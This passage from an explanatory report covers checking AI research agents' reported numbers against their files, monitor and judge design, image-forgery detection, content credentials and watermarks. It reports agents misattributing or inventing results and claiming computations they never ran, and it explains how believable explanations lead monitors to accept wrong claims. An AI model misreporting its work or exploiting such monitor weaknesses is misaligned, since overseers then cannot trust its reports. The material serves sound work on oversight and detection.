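Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors and 158 came from the result the paper described. The remaining 53 lacked support. Six of them appeared nowhere in the agent's files, and 47 did appear but belonged to another experiment, metric, run or statistic. After an adjustment for how they chose the sample, misattributed numbers make up about four in five of the unsupported ones. Some examples:

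| What the paper reported | Where the value occurs in the agent's files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed encoder | A standard deviation from a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The result of the baseline method |
| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |

The obvious automated check is to search the agent's files for each reported number. This check accepts 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers because the files contain so many values. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them certainly wrong, 88 percent of the altered numbers still matched a value in the files.

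That last result makes the "four in five" figure less certain. If an agent invented a number, it would probably occur somewhere in the files by coincidence, and an annotator could then label it as misattributed. The raw share of misattributed numbers is 47 of 53, or 89 percent, which is about what coincidence alone would produce. Coincidence probably doesn't explain the baseline's fidelity, which is the same quantity for a different method, but it could well explain the timer reading. Mixing altered numbers into the annotators' sample would show how often they label invented values as misattributed.

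Agents sometimes report work they never did. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) searched for phrases claiming that a computation had been run and found 26 responses, ten of which two experts confirmed as fabricated. The search covered only certain wordings, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Tracing a number to its source

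Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that asks a narrower question, namely whether a number belongs to the specific result that the paper describes. It involves no language model and works as follows:

1. Extract each number that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits, along with the words around it. For a number in a table, these are the row label, column header and caption.
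2. Index the agent's result files, such as logs and data tables. Leave out the paper, the agent's notes and its code, because a number in those does not show that an experiment produced it.
3. Find the entries that round to the reported number, and score how well the words attached to each entry match the words around the number.
4. Repeat the search with ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number. For 0.4583, they range from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
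5. Certify the number if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the best score of every decoy.

If C is the set of words around the number and E the set attached to the entry, the score is

$$s=\frac{|C\cap E|}{\sqrt{|C\cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}.$$

For example, if a context has eight words and an entry has five, and they share three, the score is 3/(√10 × √8) = 0.34. Dividing by the square root of the combined set's size, here ten words, stops long, generic entries from matching everything.

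In one paper, an agent reported that a "half-chain entropy" rose to 0.8749 bits. The files contain an entry named "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487. That entry scores 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certifies the number. Another paper reports an encoder's result as 0.1000, which matches 24 entries. The best match is a configuration setting that scores 0.11, so the checker doesn't certify the number.

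The table shows what each part contributes on the 211 labelled numbers that were real claims, of which 158 were traceable to the right result:

| Rule | Numbers accepted | Traceable | Altered numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value appears anywhere | 208 | 158 | 87.4% |
| The context also matches | 103 | 95 | 18.9% |
| The context matches and beats the decoys | 85 | 78 | 1.3% |

The checker excludes misattributed numbers almost entirely by using context. In this sample, the decoys don't make certified numbers more likely to be traceable, but they are the main protection against an invented number that happens to match a plausible label. With both, 78 of 85 certified numbers (92 percent) are correct. The tradeoff is lower coverage, since the checker certifies only about a quarter of the numbers in a typical paper.

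A certified number matches a record, but the agent wrote the programs that produced the record and could have edited the output. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) partly addresses this problem. Its agent attaches a few lines of code to each number it writes, and a program runs that code on the raw data to check that the result matches. The program accepts only data files that existed before the writing began and have not changed since, so the agent can't create a file while writing and then cite it. The program doesn't check whether the code computes what the sentence describes. For instance, if the code counts all 14 data series but the sentence means distinct series, of which there are 12, the program would still accept 14.

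### A language model as verifier

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the passage and the three best-matching entries, the same evidence the human annotators had seen. It recognised 95 percent of the traceable numbers, while the checker certified 49 percent. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, compared with the checker's 7. All 19 were real values from the wrong source.

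This does not make the language model the worse verifier. If rejecting a number counts as a flag, the model's d′ is about 2.0 and the checker's about 1.1, so the model is better at telling supported numbers from unsupported ones. Their criteria point in opposite directions, at 0.6 for the model and −0.6 for the checker. The model gives most numbers the benefit of the doubt, and the checker gives it to hardly any. (The model also depends on the checker to find the candidate entries.)

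The checker and the language model work well together. Of the 129 numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had not used for tuning, both accepted the same 52, and 51 of those were traceable. The researchers suggest that the checker should certify what it can and that the language model should sort the rest for human review.

### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker left 126 of the 211 labelled numbers uncertified, but 80 of those were traceable, so treating a missing certificate as proof of a false number would have been wrong in most cases. The checker withheld a certificate from 87 percent of unsupported numbers but also from 51 percent of traceable ones, so a missing certificate multiplies the odds that a number lacks support by only 1.7.

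Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed, mostly for mundane reasons. For 13, it had found the right entry, but the score fell just short, typically because the sentence reported several numbers and its other words diluted the match. For 6, the decoys matched equally well, as happens in a dense grid of similar results. For the other 18, a different entry, often a log line or one with a generic label, scored higher than the right one. Even a number that appears in no file may be legitimate, since an agent can quote it from earlier literature or calculate it while writing and never save it.

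For the same reason, the share of certified numbers is a doubtful way to compare agents. The checker certified 76 percent of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol's and 8 to 17 percent in the other agents' papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute this gap to how traceable the numbers are, because in the labelled sample the checker found about half of the traceable numbers both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the others combined. But they estimate that across all papers it finds only about a third of traceable numbers. If it found only a third of GPT-6 Astra's, it could not have certified 76 percent of all the numbers in that agent's papers. The checker must work far better on GPT-6 Astra's files, so part of the gap probably comes from clearer labels.

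In the papers that the checker could process, Claude Opus 5.5 met 93 percent of the integrity criteria used by the judge, GPT-6 Astra, but the checker certified only 14 percent of Claude's numbers. The judge has only two or three criteria per paper on tracing numbers, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that it is checking a few headline results that are correct.

### Is plausibility the cause?

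Monitors and reviewers often miss believable fabrications, but they might miss implausible ones just as often.

Nguyen and Bagci planted five wrong numbers in real papers and asked language models for reviews. More than nine in ten reviews quoted a planted number, but the reviewers' scores fell by at most about 3 points out of 100. For comparison, Nguyen and Bagci also removed the whole experiments section and every table, and no reviewer's average score fell by as much as 10 points. Because the scores barely responded even to missing evidence, the small drop after planting wrong numbers is weak evidence that the errors were too believable to matter.

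Some datasets don't allow the comparison. *MedFabric* (2026), a collection of fabricated medical answers, discards a fabrication as "easily detected" if a language model ranks the true answer above it. This is a reasonable way to make a test difficult, but it removes most of the implausible fabrications needed for the comparison.

Other tests treat implausibility as evidence of misconduct. In one task in *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), errors in the labels limit how accurate a classifier can be, and an accuracy well above 70 percent counts as fabrication if the report does not explain it. The rule is sensible where honest work cannot exceed the limit, but on its own it would pass an invented result of 69 percent. The task therefore also requires the figures and tables to be reproducible from the supplied data, which checks where the results came from.

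The study closest to the missing experiment tested how models judge answers to questions about images. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge 96 wrong and 84 correct answers while viewing the image. They kept each answer the same and changed only the accompanying explanation. Without an explanation, the models rejected 42.4 percent of wrong answers and 23.3 percent of correct ones. With an ordinary explanation supporting the answer, the models rejected 29.7 percent of wrong answers and 12.6 percent of correct ones.

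| Text attached to the answer | Average change in criterion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary explanation written afterwards | 0.39 towards accepting |
| Reasoning produced along with the answer | 0.45 towards accepting |
| Vague text with no specific content | 0.08 towards rejecting |
| Reasoning about a different question | 0.95 towards rejecting |

The supportive explanations had no clear effect on average d′, so the models became more lenient without becoming worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so someone looking only at accuracy would have missed the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions, and rejected more wrong answers when an explanation came with them.

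This is good evidence that a believable explanation can cause a judge to accept a wrong answer, and that text alone does not. But it doesn't compare plausible fabrications with implausible ones, because the vague and mismatched texts don't argue for the answer at all. A closer comparison would use explanations that support the same answer with claims the judge finds hard to believe. The models were also judging whether an answer was correct, rather than whether an agent did the work it reports.

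For research agents, the comparison would need both true and fabricated reports of ordinary and astonishing results. An experimenter could have an agent run one analysis with an ordinary result and another with an astonishing one, for example by deliberately leaving the test answers in the training data. A second agent that had run nothing would then write a matching report of a similar result for each. If a monitor reading only the reports passed more of the ordinary fabrications than the astonishing ones, plausibility would be the likely cause. The true but astonishing reports would show how many false alarms come from relying on plausibility. The experimenter could then repeat the test with the logs included to see whether the monitor uses them.

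## Reducing a detector's reliance on plausibility

When a test reveals a plausibility leak, the developer can retrain the detector, and the operator can change what the detector is shown first, what evidence it receives or how it reports its verdict. Retraining is the earliest of these interventions and usually takes the most work, but unlike a new threshold, it can make the detector better at interpreting traces.

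### Training against content

Matching the content of real and generated images, as B-Free's developers did, removes misleading differences in subject from the training data. But Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, point out that making the matched fakes with a single reconstruction process exposes the detector to only a narrow range of artifacts. They add fakes from another process to widen the range.

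Adversarial feature learning changes what the detector retains from images without altering the images themselves. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Pattern and Content Bias*, train three networks together. A feature extractor, built on the pretrained image encoder CLIP, turns each image into a list of numbers. A classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the image is real or generated. A bias network uses them to predict which generator made the image, and according to Zhang and colleagues it also learns what the image shows.

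Training alternates between two phases. In one, only the bias network learns, and its guesses improve. In the other, the researchers freeze the bias network and adjust the extractor and classifier so that the classifier succeeds and the bias network fails. If this works, the features still separate real from generated images but no longer reveal the generator or the subject. To make the bias network fail, the extractor and classifier minimise an adversarial loss with three terms:

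$$L_{\text{adv}}=L_{\text{entropy}}+0.5\,L_{\text{alignment}}+0.3\,L_{\text{reversal}}.$$

The entropy term measures how far the bias network's probabilities are from an even guess. With two generators, probabilities of 90 and 10 percent give a loss of 0.37, and an even split gives 0. The alignment term is the average dissimilarity between the features of pairs of generated images, so reducing it makes the features of all the fakes more similar. The reversal term falls as the bias network assigns more probability to the wrong generators. Reversal alone would be a poor goal, because a network that reliably picks the wrong one of two generators can still tell them apart. The entropy term counteracts this, and the bias network also keeps learning, with three updates for each update of the extractor.

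Zhang and colleagues trained this system on about 20,000 images, with fakes from two older generators, and tested it on 15 generators, including those two. They report a gain of 10.89 percentage points in accuracy over existing methods. That figure compares their 90.03 percent with the 79.14 percent of NPR, a detector from 2024. The strongest rival, Effort, scored 87.13 percent, so the lead over it is only 2.90 points. The comparison of versions of their own system is more useful:

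| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLIP and a classifier | 82.2% |
| With standard adversarial training | 85.3% |
| New losses, without alignment | 85.4% |
| New losses, without reversal | 87.7% |
| New losses, without entropy | 87.7% |
| All three new losses | 90.0% |

Adversarial training therefore seems to help with unfamiliar generators, but the evidence that it reduces reliance on content is much weaker. The entropy and reversal formulas use only generator labels, and the alignment formula uses no subject labels either, so none of them directly penalises features that reveal the subject. Zhang and colleagues support the claim about content with two-dimensional plots of the features, in which CLIP's original features cluster by subject and the retrained ones by origin. Such plots can miss subject information that remains in the other dimensions. They also can't show how often the detector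 flags genuine photographs of strange subjects. Measuring that would require a crossed test set.

A developer who wants to suppress plausibility in this way needs plausibility ratings for the training data, and should train the bias network to predict plausibility separately among the fakes and among the recordings. Suppose that 90 percent of the fakes are implausible and 90 percent of the recordings are plausible. A perfect detector's verdicts would then predict plausibility correctly for 90 percent of clips, so a bias network trained on all the clips together would penalise the detector for correct verdicts. Training on each group separately matches the condition that Veitch and colleagues derived, that scores should be independent of plausibility among clips of the same origin.

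Suppressing content can also discard useful evidence. *OmniAID* (2025) divides a generator's traces into artifacts that appear whatever the picture shows and anomalies that depend on the content. A detector that ignores content may miss the anomalies. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) argues that methods that suppress content by adding branches or penalties to a network reduce reliance on content only indirectly. One method it reviews shuffles pieces of the image inside the network, which breaks up the scene and makes the network rely more on traces of manipulation. For lie-detection probes, the most promising change is simpler and involves adding training questions that come with instructions to answer falsely.

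The tester should measure both the leak and d′ on the same crossed test set before and after any retraining. If both fall, the detector may simply have become less responsive to everything.

### Blinding and the order of evidence

An operator who can't retrain a detector may still control what information it receives and when. Forensic scientists have studied such controls for two decades, largely because of experiments by the psychologist Itiel Dror. In one, Dror and colleagues gave fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that the same examiners had matched years earlier, but told them the prints came from a notorious mistaken identification. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* recounts that the examiners were likely to change their verdict to a non-match or to "cannot decide".

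In another experiment, examiners who were told that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi changed 17 percent of their own earlier judgments, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. That figure is rough because it comes from only 24 judgments and people sometimes change their minds without new context. The general finding is better supported, since a review by Cooper and Meterko counted 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that found effects of confirmation bias.

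The simplest protection is blinding, in which someone else reads the case file and passes on only what the examiner needs. But some of the information an examiner needs can also cause bias. A fingerprint examiner has to see the suspect's print, and may then "find" its features in a smudged print from the crime scene. The FBI made this mistake in 2004, when it wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to the Madrid train bombings.

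Linear sequential unmasking, which Dror describes in *Biased and Biasing*, addresses bias by fixing the order in which an examiner sees information. The examiner documents the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's, and then receives other information, starting with the most relevant, most objective and least biasing. If the examiner later revises the first description, the original stays on record.

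Critics of blinding have long objected that context makes forensic decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* summarises a reply by Thompson, who named the criminalist's paradox. In Thompson's probability model, irrelevant information that lowers an examiner's threshold for declaring a match can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person. The model shows that this harm is possible but doesn't estimate how often it happens in real laboratories. The argument about double counting is probably a stronger reply. Blinding also takes staff time, and whoever filters the file may withhold something the examiner needed.

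The same order would suit a monitor that checks an AI agent's report. Take the agent that claimed 400 rounds of training when its logs showed 320. A monitor that reads the claim first may search the logs for "400", find it in a configuration file, and accept it. The operator can prevent this as follows:

1. A separate program turns each claim into a neutral question, such as "How many rounds of training did the agent complete?", without the claimed answer.
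2. The monitor answers from the logs alone and cites the lines it used. It may answer that the logs do not show this.
3. The program saves the answers where the monitor cannot change them.
4. The monitor reads the report and compares it with the saved answers. To revise one, it has to cite another line of the log.

The monitor should first read the logs without the agent's comments and chain of thought, because an excuse there can mislead it as easily as one in the report. It can read them at the end, since they may also reveal a plan to cheat. The procedure requires at least one extra pass over long logs and covers only the claims that the program extracts. If only numbers need checking, the claim-to-evidence checker takes less compute.

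The forensic experiments tested people, so they are only indirect evidence that this order would help a language model. A swap test would test this directly by pairing the same logs with two reports, one believable and one astonishing, that make claims about the same quantities. The monitor's saved answers should agree apart from random variation. If it then revises more answers in favour of the believable report than of the astonishing one, plausibility is influencing the comparison.

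### Separate scores, thresholds and an "undetermined" verdict

Operators who buy a finished detector can often change only how they use its output. Their first improvement is to request separate scores, one for origin based on traces and one for plausibility based on content. For the van clip, the scores might be "traces favour fabrication by 50 to 1" and "very ordinary scene". A reviewer can then count plausibility only once. This requires a second model, and some reviewers may still give the plausibility score too much weight. They could record their view of the traces before seeing that score, which would apply sequential unmasking to them too.

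An "origin score" may still reflect plausibility, so the tester should check it for a leak too. If it has one, the operator can instead use a separate threshold for each plausibility level, which raised detection on the insurer's claims from 45 to 51 percent. To set these thresholds, the insurer needs enough authentic clips of both ordinary and odd scenes. With 200 authentic clips of odd scenes, the 95 percent margin of error on an 8 percent false alarm rate is almost 4 percentage points.

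A forger might respond by adding something implausible to a clip, because under the new threshold the detector needs more evidence to flag implausible scenes. In this example, the addition would make the fake more likely to be caught, since the detector still catches 60 percent of implausible fakes and only 49 percent of plausible ones. The trick could work against another detector, so the operator should compare these two rates before changing the thresholds.

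An "undetermined" verdict needs two thresholds, with the uncertain clips between them. Suppose the insurer sets the upper one so that the detector flags 2 percent of recordings of plausible scenes, and the lower one so that it passes 5 percent of the fakes. At the detector's d′ of 1.4, the results are:

| Plausible scenes | Flagged | Undetermined | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authentic** | 2% | 58% | 40% |
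| **Fabricated** | 26% | 69% | 5% |

More than half of the clips end up undetermined. That fairly reflects the detector's weakness, but somebody now has to investigate all those clips or accept the risk. Plausibility can also influence which clips are left undetermined. Context moved some of Dror's examiners from "match" to "cannot decide", and a detector could similarly move every genuine deer clip from "genuine" to "undetermined". If the insurer withholds payment until it has investigated, the owner of the deer clip is not much better off than after a false alarm. Testers should therefore report the undetermined rate for each of the four cells and include undetermined clips when they calculate accuracy.

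### Content Credentials

A good fake lacks traces of its origin, and making better use of a detector's output cannot supply them. The remaining option is to collect evidence of an item's origin while someone is making it.

A Content Credential is a signed record that usually travels in a file's metadata. It can list the device or program that made the file, later edits and any use of AI. The signing software calculates a hash, a short number that changes if the protected parts of the file change, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a public key. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) explains that "valid" means the record and the file are intact, and "trusted" means the signer is also on C2PA's Trust List. "No Content Credentials found" means that nobody attached a record or that something removed it.

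C2PA acknowledges that even a trusted credential does not prove that the content is true. If the haulage firm played its generated van clip on a large screen and filmed the screen, the camera could give the recording a valid signature. The system also cannot identify AI-generated content that carries no credentials, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media.

The C2PA standard reached version 2.4 in 2026, and 54 products from 31 companies had passed its conformance programme by 14 May. Google's Pixel phones and cameras from Canon, Leica, Nikon and Sony support C2PA credentials. But the credentials still disappear easily. IPTC notes that LinkedIn, for example, shows a badge on images with valid credentials but removes the credentials from the copy it displays.

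A more serious problem is security. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, conclude that C2PA's specifications do not achieve their own security goals and that nobody should yet rely on them for journalism or legal evidence. They report several practical failures:

- A Nikon camera signed an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. More than six months later, one conforming checker called the signature valid and another called it invalid.
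- The researchers changed the location stored in a Pixel 10 Pro photograph. The checker displayed the false location without a warning, because the standard allows parts of a file to remain unprotected.
- An image from the Arizona Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

IPTC says recent versions have fixed early security problems, for example by requiring secure timestamps. Golaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker can replace a timestamp without being noticed, and they say version 2.4 addresses none of their concerns. Since they demonstrate the attacks on real files, an insurer should assume the problems remain until somebody shows otherwise. It should also run its own checks on expired, revoked and deliberately altered records.

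### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the item itself, made by small changes to pixels or sound, or by a statistical preference for certain words. It holds less information than a credential, but it can survive copying and often survives a screenshot.

In 2026 watermarks became common in commercial AI products. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in May that OpenAI's images would carry Google's SynthID watermark as well as credentials. OpenAI added audio in July and text in the European Union in October. Anthropic now marks text from its current Claude models and many older ones, and attaches credentials to supported files. Mistral followed on 2 December. Marking is always on in its Vibe product and off by default for developers who use its API.

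Much of this timing is due to the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the Act's marking duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The code is voluntary, and Search Engine Journal reports that it had about 190 signatories by the end of July.

A watermark is usually weaker evidence of AI authorship than people expect. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that Claude may only have proofread or translated a marked text. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* warns that its detector may flag a whole document when AI wrote only part of it, and that it sometimes flags text with no watermark. The detector works best on long passages where the model had more freedom in choosing words. Plausibility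 may therefore still matter. A formulaic report leaves the model fewer choices than a strange story does, so the detector would probably miss the report more often.

Watermarks also have drawbacks for users. OpenAI abandoned a plan for text watermarks after almost 30 percent of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use it less, according to Search Engine Journal. Li (2026), in *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*, found that the two programs embed a hidden identifier, issued by Microsoft's server, in images that the user's own computer generates. Such an identifier could in principle link an image to the request that produced it. Anthropic's file credentials carry no information that identifies the user, according to Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*.

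A credential and a watermark can also contradict each other. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, signed watermarked AI images with records that described an ordinary edit and did not mention AI, which the standard permits. Each check passed on its own. They recommend reading both results together:

| | AI watermark found | No AI watermark found |
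|---|---|---|
| **Valid credential** | Consistent if the credential discloses AI, contradictory if it does not | The credential is the only evidence |
| **No valid credential** | Evidence of AI, but no history | No evidence from either |

This joint check sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, but the result is less impressive because the researchers had embedded the watermarks and written the records themselves. The check requires very few resources, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) sensibly treats a contradiction as a reason to investigate rather than as a verdict. An operator can test the whole procedure by attaching correct records to strange items, removing them from ordinary ones, and checking that the verdicts follow the records.

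### Execution logs

For an AI agent, the closest equivalent is an execution log that the computing environment writes and the agent can't alter. The log proves that a command ran and what the command returned, but not that the analysis was sound, the data were right or the report's conclusion follows.

Logs take up storage and can contain private data. According to the law firm PLMJ, the EU's code treats logging only as a complement to metadata and watermarks. Operators can test their logs by deleting or altering a few entries in copies and counting how many changes their verification software detects.

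### When a record is missing

Official advice on files without credentials varies. C2PA's deployment guidance recommends treating them cautiously. C2PA's general explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust them, and says that the standard should not create a two-tier system. IPTC hopes that a missing credential will one day be enough to suggest that content may be untrustworthy.

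These positions make sense for different levels of adoption. If a share *a* of authentic items and a share *f* of fakes carry a readable record, the likelihood ratio for a missing record is

$$\frac{P(\text{missing}\mid F)}{P(\text{missing}\mid A)}=\frac{1-f}{1-a}.$$

Suppose that the prior probability of fabrication is 10 percent and that no fakes carry a credential. If 5 percent of authentic clips have credentials, a missing credential raises the probability of fabrication only to 10.5 percent. If 95 percent have them, the probability rises to 69 percent. But applying this average can be unfair to individuals. A customer whose old phone can't sign anything would never have a credential, so its absence isn't evidence about whether that customer's clip is fake.

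A missing AI watermark would be evidence of authenticity if most fakes carried one, but forgers can choose a generator that adds none or try to remove the mark. So OpenAI's checker gives no definite result when it finds neither a watermark nor metadata. When a log entry is missing, the right response is to ask the agent to repeat the run with logging on, if practical.

The insurer can request original files for all large claims and a random sample of the rest. It should not request them only when a scene looks odd, because the haulage firm would then never have to produce one.

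The table gives the remedy to try first for each failure pattern.

| Failure pattern | Remedy | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags odd scenes too readily, but d′ is similar at both plausibility levels | Separate thresholds | Compare false alarm rates on new authentic clips |
| Image detector learned the subjects in its training data | Content-matched or adversarial training | Measure the leak and d′ on a crossed test set |
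| Detector has a low d′ on plausible fakes | Training on better traces, or signed records | Measure d′ on new plausible items |
| Probe follows obedience instead of truth | Training items whose instructions demand a false answer | Test on new instructions and characters |
| Reviewer counts plausibility twice | Separate scores, with traces shown first | Compare reviewers' estimates with known origins |
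| Monitor accepts a believable excuse | Logs first, account afterwards | Swap the account and keep the logs |
| Report uses a real number from the wrong experiment | Claim-to-evidence checker | Plant altered and misplaced numbers |
| Detector gives firm verdicts on weak traces | "Undetermined" verdict | Report its rate in all four cells |
| Model misjudges whether it wrote a passage | Log of the model's output | Insert passages and compare with the log |
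| Credential and watermark disagree | Joint check, then investigation | Test files with known contradictions |
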